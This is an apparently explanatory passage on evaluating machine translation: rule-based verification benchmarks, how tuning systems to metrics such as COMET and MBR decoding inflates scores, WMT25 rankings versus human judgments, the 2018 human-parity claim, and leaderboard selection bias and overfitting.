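| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.3% | 80.0 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.8% | 83.1 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 84.8 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 77.2 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
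| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The generic judge scored Gemma 4's own translations above the human ones, even though Gemma 4's broke at least one rule in 88% of cases. The verifier's ranking was much closer to the human raters', differing only in the order of Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.7 Plus. The human translations passed almost by definition, since an example could enter the benchmark only if its human translation passed. But the raters also ranked the human translations first before seeing the rules, which is better evidence of their quality.

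Changing the model also affected the verifier's results less than the judge's. With six different models as verifiers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate ranged from 37% to 44%. With the same six models as generic judges, the average score of the human translations ranged from 62 to 91.

### What happens when systems see the rules

When Zouhar and colleagues also gave the language models the rules before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models first wrote their own rules for each text, the rate reached only 13.0%.

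The models could therefore produce an acceptable translation in most cases, but did not recognise what was difficult about the text. However, some rules practically supply the answer. One requires *babka* to mean a pastry, so a model that follows it doesn't have to work out the meaning. The 89.8% doesn't show what a user could achieve with a better general prompt, because a user who knew where the system would go wrong would often already know the correct translation.

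The jump also shows how easily contamination could ruin the benchmark. The examples, correct translations and rules are all public, so a model that learned the rules during training might pass without being better at translating new texts. The researchers ask developers not to train on the data and plan to keep adding examples.

### What a collection of failures can measure

Contributors searched for failures, so a pass rate of 44% does not mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro fails on more than half of everyday texts. Some of the examples are puzzles, such as translating "Thr r nl 4 lft" into German, also without vowels. Metaphors are the most common difficulty, with 1,082 examples, but they would be much rarer in pump manuals.

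Even on these texts, a failed rule may not make the whole translation bad. Before seeing the rules, human raters gave Gemini's translations an average of 77.0, which on their scale means a translation needs only light proofreading. Seeing the rules lowered the average by nearly nine points. The raters may have overlooked real errors at first, or they may have considered some less important than the contributors did.

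Selecting texts this way also disadvantages the systems that contributors saw. Suppose ten equally good systems each have a 50% chance of passing any text, and their failures are unrelated. About 5% of texts would qualify because no more than two systems pass them. The ten systems would average an 18% pass rate on those texts, while an equally good eleventh system would still pass 50%. The eleventh would look far better only because nobody had used it to choose the texts.

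In practice, systems often fail on the same texts, which reduces this bias. Contributors never saw 19 of the 29 systems in the test, and the best of those, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 21%. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite texts to make them harder for one translation system, and the rewritten texts were harder for other systems too. But many of the 19 unseen systems are small or old, so their low scores cannot rule out an advantage for a new leading model.

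Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues accept that the examples are not typical, and describe the benchmark as "a stress test rather than an estimate of typical translation quality", meant to expose weaknesses that developers can fix. It suits that purpose well because a failed rule, unlike a score of 83, identifies the problem. But the selection bias remains, and it matters whenever someone uses the pass rates to rank a system that contributors saw against one that they did not.

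A team that needs hard texts for a fair comparison can choose them using systems outside the comparison, or a model such as Sentinel that uses only the source text. It can also use the verification rules without the selection method. For the warning "Do not open the valve unless the pump is off", the pump maker could require the German translation to make clear that the pump must be off first. If it writes such rules for a random sample of its warnings before seeing either system's output, the pass rates will measure how often each system gets those points right in the company's own warnings.

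## Checking whether a system was tuned to the metric

A system can score too highly, even on new and difficult texts, if its developers tuned it to the scoring metric. Metric tuning means training a system, or selecting its outputs, to raise an automatic score. This isn't dishonest, and it often improves translations. But the score tends to rise more than the quality does, which makes comparisons with other systems unfair.

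### How developers use metrics to build systems

The mildest way to tune a system to a metric is to filter its training data. Developers score millions of translated sentences with a reference-free metric such as CometKiwi and train only on the highest-scoring ones.

Other methods work while the system is translating. In reranking, the system generates several candidate translations, a reference-free metric scores each one, and a program keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Minimum Bayes risk decoding also chooses among candidates, but it uses a metric that needs a reference, and the candidates serve as references for one another. The program keeps the candidate h for which this average is highest:

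average = [u(h, c₁) + u(h, c₂) + … + u(h, cₙ)] / n

Here c₁ to cₙ are the candidates, and u(h, c) is the metric's score for h when c is the reference. The idea is that a translation similar to many other plausible ones is a safe choice.

Suppose a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese source text gives the seller's reply as "not yet, it can only go out in the afternoon". A system produces three candidates:

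- A: "The seller said not yet, it would ship in the afternoon."
- B: "The seller said it wasn't in stock yet and would ship in the afternoon."
- C: "The seller said they didn't have it in stock yet but could ship it that afternoon."

| Candidate | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 66 | 78.7 |
| B | 70 | 100 | 90 | 86.7 |
| C | 66 | 90 | 100 | 85.3 |

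B wins although only A is correct, because B and C contain the same mistake. The scores are invented, but the mistake comes from *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024), in which a language model produced 128 candidate translations of this sentence. Decoding with the metrics MetricX and XCOMET-XXL selected a translation in which the seller did not have the item in stock. A human annotator gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. The model's ordinary output, produced by taking the most probable next word each time, received none.

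Developers can also use a metric as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces translations, a metric or LLM judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Preference training is similar, but the model learns from pairs in which one translation scored higher. A model trained either way may reflect the metric's biases even when it produces only one translation.

The reward used to train Tencent's Hunyuan-MT model had four parts, according to *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*. The first two were quality scores, one from XCOMET-XXL and one from the language model DeepSeek-V3, using a prompt adapted from GEMBA. The third rewarded the model for matching important terms in the reference. The fourth penalised repetition, because models tended to repeat themselves late in training.

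### Why the score rises faster than the quality

A metric's score can be thought of as a translation's true quality plus an error. Choosing the candidate with the highest score favours both good translations and those the metric scores too highly.

Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the metric's errors have one of 4. If the two are unrelated and follow a normal distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The best of 20 candidates will then score about 9.3 points above the average candidate. Its true advantage is smaller:

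true gain = 9.3 × 3² / (3² + 4²) = about 3.4 points

A second metric with unrelated errors would show the true gain of 3.4 points. But if its errors were as large as the first metric's and had a 0.5 correlation with them, it would show a gain of 9.3 × (9 + 0.5 × 16) / 25 = 6.3 points. Switching to a metric with related errors therefore removes only part of the exaggeration. Trained metrics often have related errors because they learn from similar human ratings.

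Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025). They had a translation model produce 20 candidate translations for each English–Chinese segment in WMT's 2023 test set, then chose among them with minimum Bayes risk decoding.

| Evaluation metric | Ordinary output | Chosen with COMET-22 | Chosen with BLEURT, another trained metric |
|---|---|---|---|
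| COMET-22 | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations it had helped choose. The COMET-22 gain of 1.16 points would normally be convincing, since human raters agree with gaps of 0.94 points about 90% of the time. But the 90% figure comes from comparing ordinary systems, so it probably overstates how often people would prefer these translations. English–Chinese was also the most extreme of the four directions tested. In the other three, the trained metrics agreed on whether the output had improved.

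LLM judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2, a language model built for evaluation, was used to choose the Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET-22 score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Filtering the training data caused less distortion. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. Choosing the pairs with CometKiwi instead of at random improved the scores on all nine evaluation metrics, so the translations had probably improved. However, the scores could not be used to determine which filter was best, because xCOMET and MetricX each scored the model trained on its own selection of data highest.

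Kovacs and colleagues tested whether people saw the improvements that metrics measured in translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Annotators used MQM to score translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. On a wider set of 14 pairs, choosing translations with MetricX had raised the average XCOMET-XXL score from 82.3 to 85.5, although XCOMET-XXL was not used to choose them. But the annotators generally found no improvement over the model's ordinary output in translations chosen with a single metric, and in four combinations of metric and language pair they found the chosen translations significantly worse. On Chinese–English manuals, for example, the average penalty rose from 1.70 to 2.60 with MetricX, mostly because of accuracy errors.

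Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from better fluency, and that recent language models are already fluent. Their results come from one model, with only one annotator per translation.

### How WMT25 combined its automatic metrics

The organisers of WMT25 knew that some teams had tuned their systems to metrics, so they combined five scores into one, called AutoRank. Two came from LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, both prompted with GEMBA-ESA. The other three came from the trained metrics XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL.

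These scores have different scales, so the organisers first converted each one:

z = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

The 25th percentile is the score that a quarter of systems fall below. Dividing by the distance from the best score to this point, instead of to the worst score, prevents one terrible system from squeezing all the others together. The organisers then averaged each system's z values with equal weights and stretched the averages onto a scale from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, where N is the number of systems:

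AutoRank = 1 + (N − 1) × (best average − system's average) / (best average − worst average)

An AutoRank of 3.4 shows how far a system is from the top, not that it came third or fourth. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only the overlap metric chrF++, because nobody had shown that the other metrics were reliable for these languages.

Combining metrics gave only limited protection against tuning. Tencent's reward included a larger version of XCOMET-XL and a GEMBA-style judge, and the company had filtered training data with CometKiwi. Of the five scores in AutoRank, only MetricX had no close relative in the development of Tencent's models. English–Czech scores from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* illustrate the result, with the later human scores added for comparison:

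| Scoring method | Shy-hunyuan-MT (Tencent) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.576 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to zero is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 | −6.6 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 89.7 |
| Human annotators | 87.1 | 88.7 | 80.8 |

All three trained metrics scored Tencent's system highest, while both judges scored it slightly below the other two. Averaging the scores hid this disagreement, which could have warned readers that the system's first place was doubtful. The judges were not reliable either, since they scored GPT-4.1 above Tencent's system, while the human annotators put GPT-4.1 well below it.

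### What the human evaluation changed

Tencent's system came first by AutoRank in all 16 language pairs that people evaluated except English–Bhojpuri. The table gives its place as a range where the organisers could not statistically separate it from its neighbours, and counts human translations as competitors.

| Language pair | Tencent's human score | Gemini's human score | Tencent's place |
|---|---|---|---|
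| English–Korean (MQM) | −2.5 | −2.7 | 1–3 |
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 91.8 | 92.9 | 2–3 |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| English–Serbian | 92.2 | 94.2 | 2–4 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | −6.1 | −4.4 | 3–7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 88.4 | 90.3 | 4–5 |
| Czech–German | 87.2 | 90.7 | 4–7 |
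| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English–Maasai | 4.8 | 9.8 | 6 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |

MQM scores are penalties, so scores closer to zero are better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group of machine systems in 14 of the 16 language pairs, all except English–Chinese and English–Egyptian Arabic. Tencent's system shared first place only in Korean and Italian.

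In the WMT25 findings, Kocmi and colleagues say only that metric tuning may explain the difference. It cannot explain every row, because the Maasai ranking used only chrF++, which was not among Tencent's rewards. In Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, an error that many metrics overlook. The four systems with the best AutoRank in that pair all received human scores below 4, but any system that wrote the wrong variety could have ranked well and still received low human scores, even without metric tuning.

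Tencent's tuned model, which has only 7 billion parameters, was still the best entry in the track for small, open models, winning in 10 language pairs. But its lead over much larger models on automatic metrics does not prove that it translated better.

Cohere's entries show more directly what tuning can do. Command A is a general language model, and CommandA-WMT is a version adapted for the competition with preference training and minimum Bayes risk decoding. People scored both systems in seven language pairs where AutoRank used its full set of metrics.

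| Language pair | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
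| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The adapted version scored better on AutoRank in all seven language pairs, but people scored it higher in only five, and the Italian and Korean gains were too small to be reliable. A developer relying on AutoRank would have released it for Czech–German and Egyptian Arabic too, where people preferred the original. The two versions differed in their training data and use of reasoning, so metric tuning is not the only possible cause of the disagreement between AutoRank and the human scores.

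### What Tencent reported

The organisers published their preliminary ranking in August 2025 to help teams write their papers, and said that the results of the human evaluation would replace it. Tencent's technical report came out in September, before those results. Its abstract cites "ranking first in 30 out of 31 language pairs" as evidence of the models' robustness, without mentioning that the ranking was automatic. A reader could easily have taken this for the official result.

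Tencent also used XCOMET-XXL both as a training reward and as a main evaluation metric. On WMT24++, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.5. In Tencent's own human evaluation, on a different set of Chinese and English texts, Gemini scored slightly higher, at 3.22 out of 4 against 3.19. For translation between Mandarin and minority languages, Tencent's model scored higher than Gemini on XCOMET-XXL (60.8 to 58.1) but lower on CometKiwi (41.6 to 54.2). Tencent's discussion highlights the XCOMET-XXL result.

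Tencent's claims about WMT26 are more modest. *Hy-MT3* describes the company's largest new model as close to the strongest systems that answer without a separate reasoning step. The main metric is now TransRubric, which averages the scores of two LLM judges that list errors before scoring. Tuning is still a concern because Tencent developed this metric itself, partly to guide its model development.

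On the WMT26 texts, Tencent's new model scored 12.6 points higher than its predecessor with TransRubric, the company's own metric, but only 5.7 points higher with GEMBA, which used a different judge. TransRubric may simply spread scores more widely, which would make even an untuned model look tuned to it. Adding a reasoning step to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a competing model, also produced about twice as large a gain with TransRubric (8.9 points) as with GEMBA (4.3). Tencent's model ranked third among the systems without a reasoning step by TransRubric and fourth by GEMBA, so its rank hardly depends on the company's own metric. Both metrics use LLM judges and references, however, so they could share some errors.

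### Scoring with a metric the developer did not use

The simplest check is to score the system with a metric the developer did not use. This requires knowing every step at which the developer used a metric, including filtering data and choosing which checkpoint to release. The evaluation metric should also work differently from those the developer used. XCOMET and CometKiwi, for example, belong to the same family, so one is a weak check on a system tuned to the other.

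Adding an overlap metric helps, but a good paraphrase can also lower its score, so it is better to treat a conflict between metrics as a reason to read the translations. Pombal and colleagues found that the conflict between COMET-22 and chrF came from about a third of the segments, so a team could start with those.

Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. Their method, MintAdjust, is trained to predict the affected metric's score from the scores of several other metrics, using translations by systems that were not tuned to the affected metric. It then predicts what a tuned system's score would normally be. On WMT's 2024 data, it ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs. It also did better than that year's AutoRank. Users need to know which metric caused the problem, and the method cannot correct errors that all the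 other metrics share.

Developers can reduce the harm by using several metrics. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and kept the candidate with the best average rank. Annotators found the translations chosen with the best combination of metrics significantly better than the model's ordinary output. But each metric used in development leaves evaluators one fewer for an independent check.

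Results from WMT26's competition for evaluation methods, which Tencent reproduces, suggest that some popular metrics have become less useful. On a measure that averages agreement with human judgments of segments and of systems, the best LLM judges reached about 0.83, chrF 0.75, xCOMET 0.68 and CometKiwi 0.58. xCOMET and CometKiwi may have scored low partly because systems were tuned to them, though neither metric was designed for that year's translation instructions. LLM judges may lose their advantage as more developers use them as training rewards. Developers can also tune systems to verification rules once the rules are public.

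### Letting people decide

Human evaluation is the strongest defence because the annotators' scores were not available while the developers were tuning the system. But different human evaluations can also produce different winners. The three sets of English–Russian ratings that Popov and colleagues compared are an example. The professional translators scored accuracy and fluency separately, which gives these ranks:

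| Translation | Official ESA | In-house ESA | Translators, accuracy | Translators, fluency | Translators, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Human reference | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Yandex | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| ONLINE-G | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

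Llama 3 came last in every evaluation, so the rankings differ mainly among the better translations. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, because the official scores of the first seven were not statistically distinguishable. But the order also depends on how quality is defined. Claude was second for accuracy and fifth for fluency, while Yandex was sixth for accuracy and third for fluency.

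The scoring formula alone can change the winner. When Popov and colleagues computed MQM scores from the same error marks used in the translators' other rankings, Dubformer came first, Claude second and the human reference third. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, which had an interest in a method that gives more weight to fluency, though its system stayed fifth on the average of the two scores.

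Annotators who follow the same protocol also disagree. Tencent had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Ten runs of TransRubric varied by only 3.3 points. That makes TransRubric more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate, since its judges can repeat the same mistake in every run. In Tencent's comparison with a standard set by experts, TransRubric agreed on 59.9% of translation pairs and the average annotator on 54.7%.

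The WMT25 results have similar weaknesses. The correlation between annotators was only 0.23 for English–Chinese, one of the two pairs in which Tencent's system scored higher than Gemini. The organisers list only one annotator each for English–Czech and Czech–German, so agreement between annotators can't be measured for those pairs.

In English–Serbian, some annotators marked every word as an error when a system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and gave such segments from 10 to 90 points. A researcher then re-examined 40 documents, marking both errors and unusually idiomatic passages. Gemini, Tencent's system and the human translation did best when both were counted. GemTrans, which was in the middle of the official ranking, had the most idiomatic text, at 5.7% of its words, but also many grammatical errors. Its rank therefore depends on whether the evaluation rewards good phrasing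 or only penalises mistakes.

The pump maker's annotators already score translations without knowing which system produced them. The same annotators should also score both systems, so that a strict annotator affects both equally, and the scoring plan should state how much weight accuracy and fluency each get. For the manuals, a system like Claude in the Russian study would be a better choice than one like Yandex, because a clumsy safety warning is less dangerous than a wrong one. Customers might notice clumsy phrasing more often in the support chats, so the company could give fluency more weight there.

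## How leaderboards direct translation research

A leaderboard ranks systems by a single metric score. Developers tune their systems to raise that score partly because high scores help them publish and attract publicity. Reviewers may reject a paper whose method does not come first, and a company can advertise a first place to customers who will never read the evaluation. Researchers and companies therefore have much less reason to work on improvements that do not raise the score.

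Kocmi and colleagues report that 11 teams at WMT25 used minimum Bayes risk decoding and nine used reference-free quality scores in other ways. These methods often require a system to produce and score many candidate translations for each text, and the ranking doesn't account for that extra computation.

### What users pay for a better score

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, analyse this problem using the economic concept of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer that cares only about rank, and compare its preferences with those of people who use language software.

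Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, but on a leaderboard a gain counts only if it changes a system's rank. In one example, a simple statistical model scores 78%, a small neural network 81% and the leading large model 92%. Some users would be happy with a light model that scored 85%, but researchers have little incentive to build one because it would score far below the leader.

Most rankings also ignore the cost of using a model. The WMT25 organisers published what they paid to translate the main test set, or an estimate for open models, but these costs did not affect the ranking. The table shows these costs with the human scores for English–Czech.

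| Model | Cost | Tokens produced | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $250.80 | 16.4 million | 88.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | $31.70 | 3.5 million | 80.8 |
| Command A | $35.30 | 3.0 million | 76.4 |

Gemini cost about eight times as much as GPT-4.1, mainly because it used a reasoning step. The main test set contained roughly a million words across all languages, so at these prices the pump maker's 5 million words a year would cost a little over $1,000 with Gemini and about $150 with GPT-4.1. Both amounts are far less than the cost of having translators correct the manuals, so the company should choose the better translations. A company that offers free translation to millions of people might choose differently. In the support chats, speed could matter more than price because customers have to wait for the reasoning step to finish.

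Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's third concern is robustness. A model that handles unusual input well, or works equally well for different groups of people, does not rank higher for it unless the test measures these qualities. In WMT25, six test suites showed that leading systems still had trouble with non-standard text, specialised terms and, in some language pairs, gender. The organisers published these results but did not count them towards the ranking.

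No single ranking can suit every user, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require submissions to report figures such as model size, speed and energy use. Users could then exclude models that are too large or slow and rank the rest using their own weights. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that people build more efficient models even without such a requirement. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the language model it imitates, and keeps 97% of that model's language understanding. WMT has also introduced a track for small models and a separate task on model compression.

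### English–German scores on the WMT 2014 news test

For years after WMT released its 2014 English–German news test, researchers used it to show that new translation methods worked. HyperAI's *Machine Translation On Wmt2014 English German*, a copy of a public leaderboard, has 91 entries. Of the first 20, which are in no particular order, 19 have a BLEU score. Twelve of those scores are between 28 and 31. These are the other seven:

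| Entry | BLEU | What was different about the system |
|---|---|---|
| CMLM+LAT | 27.35 | Predicts many words at once, for speed |
| Lite Transformer | 26.5 | Small and light |
| Average Attention Network | 26.05 | Faster translation |
| GLAT | 25.21 | Predicts many words at once, for speed |
| FlowSeq | 22.94 | Predicts many words at once, for speed |
| PBMT | 20.7 | Older statistical technology |
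| Unsupervised NMT + Transformer | 17.16 | Learned without translated sentence pairs |

Five of the seven were designed to be faster or smaller, so a ranking by BLEU reflects their loss in translation quality but not their gains in speed or size. The leaderboard has columns for hardware use and the number of operations, but almost all of them are empty. This supports Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's view that developers will seldom report such figures unless a leaderboard requires them.

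The order of the higher-scoring systems means little. Three of them scored 29.52, 29.56 and 29.57. In Koehn's experiment, a 3,000-sentence test set, about the size of this one, usually failed to detect a true difference of half a point. The entries also come from separate papers, which may have computed BLEU differently.

The gaps are also small for German-to-English translation. Papers With Code 2's *Machine Translation on WMT2014 German-English* lists Bi-SimCut, from June 2022, first with 35.15 and BiBERT, from September 2021, second with 34.94. The 0.21 gap is far below the 0.78 that Kocmi and colleagues found necessary for even 60% agreement with human raters. Bi-SimCut could therefore claim a new record with a gain that is almost no evidence of which system people would prefer.

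The leaderboard is stronger evidence of large improvements than of small ones. The best neural systems in this group scored about ten BLEU points higher than the statistical system, far more than chance or a different way of computing the score could explain. As gains shrank, the test became much less useful for deciding which new ideas worked.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) made the famous claim that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators on another WMT news test, from 2017. By parity they meant that human ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the system's translations and the professionals'. They did not claim that the system made no errors, or that the result would hold for other languages and subjects.

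Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence and one translation at a time and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurately the translation conveyed the sentence's meaning.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Combo-6, Microsoft's highest-rated research system | 69.0 |
| New human translation | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
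| WMT's original human reference | 62.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Microsoft's Combo-6 system and the new human translation were statistically tied. If Microsoft had compared Combo-6 only with WMT's original reference, it could have claimed that the system was better than humans. Combo-6 was also a compute-intensive research system that chose among candidate translations from nine models. Microsoft Translator, the service available to customers, scored 13 points lower.

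The researchers took more care than was usual at the time. They followed established WMT methods, repeated the evaluation on different samples, and released the translations and ratings. Two other teams used this data to test the claim and published their results within about five months.

### Why the test favoured the machine

About half of the 2,001 Chinese source sentences had been professionally translated from English, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, which makes it easier to translate.

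Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, measured the effect. Five people ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of up to 503 sentences, with the neighbouring sentences in view. The team converted the rankings into scores, where higher is better:

| Original language of the text | Human | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
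| English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

The human translation was significantly better than the machine translation for texts first written in Chinese, but the difference was not significant for texts first written in English. Toral and colleagues then re-analysed Microsoft's own ratings and found that the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on originally Chinese sentences, a borderline significant result, but had no lead on originally English ones.

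The choice of raters also mattered. Toral and colleagues used two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers with no translation qualifications. On originally Chinese text, the human translation led Microsoft's by 1.05 points in the professionals' rankings. Its lead in the researchers' rankings was only 0.38 points and was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, although their agreement was still low (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.13 for the researchers). This evidence is limited because there were only two professionals, and the researchers may also have judged differently from Microsoft's crowd workers.

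In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) looked at the effect of rating single sentences. They used only articles first written in Chinese and hired professional translators to choose between the human translation and Combo-6's. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese source, and others judged only the quality of the English. The table leaves out ties.

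| Question | Text shown | Preferred the human translation | Preferred the machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 99 | 44 |

Only the first row shows no significant preference. One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone rating one sentence at a time could not notice the name changing, but a reader of the whole article could easily think it was about three different apps.

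Läubli and colleagues' professional raters judged only text originally written in Chinese, but still saw no significant difference in accuracy between human and machine translations of single sentences. This agrees with Microsoft's finding about isolated sentences, and suggests that even with better raters and no translationese, raters sometimes needed context to see a difference. Treating Microsoft's finding as evidence of parity in news translation was a mistake, since people read whole articles. More claims of parity followed WMT's 2019 round, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined them.

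### Where human translations ranked in 2025

By 2025, WMT had dealt with most of these problems. All source texts were originally in the source language, and annotators saw several segments of a document together. The raters still varied. Professional translators scored the Estonian and Korean translations, for example, while a selected group of bilingual workers from a crowdsourcing platform scored the Russian and Ukrainian ones.

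Under these stricter conditions, human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. The table shows the position of human translations in 13 of the 15 pairs.

| Group | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| First | English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese–Chinese |
| Second | English–Chinese, English–Ukrainian, Czech–German, Czech–Ukrainian |
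| Third | English–Czech, English–Russian |
| Fourth | English–Serbian |

WMT25 shows that the best systems can now beat a professional translation in many language pairs without the advantages Microsoft's system had in 2018. A different translator might still have beaten these systems, since the two translations people wrote from scratch in Microsoft's evaluation were more than 6 points apart. WMT25 did not include Chinese–English, so it cannot show when machines reached parity on the task Microsoft chose.

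### How selection inflates the best score

A leaderboard can also mislead when the evaluation contains no mistakes. Suppose a team trains ten equally good versions of a system and tests them all on the same texts. Their scores will differ by chance, and the team will naturally report the highest.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The excess grows with the number of runs:

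| Equally good runs | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If the standard error is 0.5 BLEU, the best of ten runs will seem about 0.8 points better than it is. A rival that tested an equally good system only once would not get this advantage. The same thing happens when ten teams each submit one system, so first place on a crowded leaderboard is partly luck.

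Significance tests do not solve the problem if the team does not account for having picked the best of several versions. Suppose each of ten versions has a 5% chance of appearing significantly better than an equally good baseline. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

In practice the effect is usually smaller, because all the versions translate the same texts and chance affects their scores in partly the same way. Teams can avoid the problem by using a separate tuning set to choose between versions. A team that has already compared several versions on the test set should report how many it compared and their average score as well as the best.

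### What happens when teams learn from their scores

When developers use each test score to decide what to try next, a system can, over many rounds, become better suited to the test set without improving on other texts. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if developers never see the test texts. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles for AI. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

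Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far this can go with a deliberate attack. Imagine a leaderboard based on 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers:

1. The attacker submits many sets of random answers.
2. The attacker keeps the sets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, the attacker submits the most common answer among the sets kept.

Each of those sets of answers was slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote adds up the small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions would give a final score of about 61%. But the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. When Blum and Hardt checked the final answers on 8,000 other questions, only about half were right.

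A translation team would not submit random words, but it can accumulate chance gains in a similar way if it tries hundreds of settings and keeps each one that raises the score a little.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again. With a margin of 0.5 points, five submissions might produce these results:

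| Submission | Actual score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| 5 | 80.9 | 80.5 |

The fourth score is rounded to the nearest half point. The team never learns that its second attempt scored slightly higher than its first, so it cannot build on a difference that may be due to chance. The disadvantage is that rounding also hides small but real improvements.

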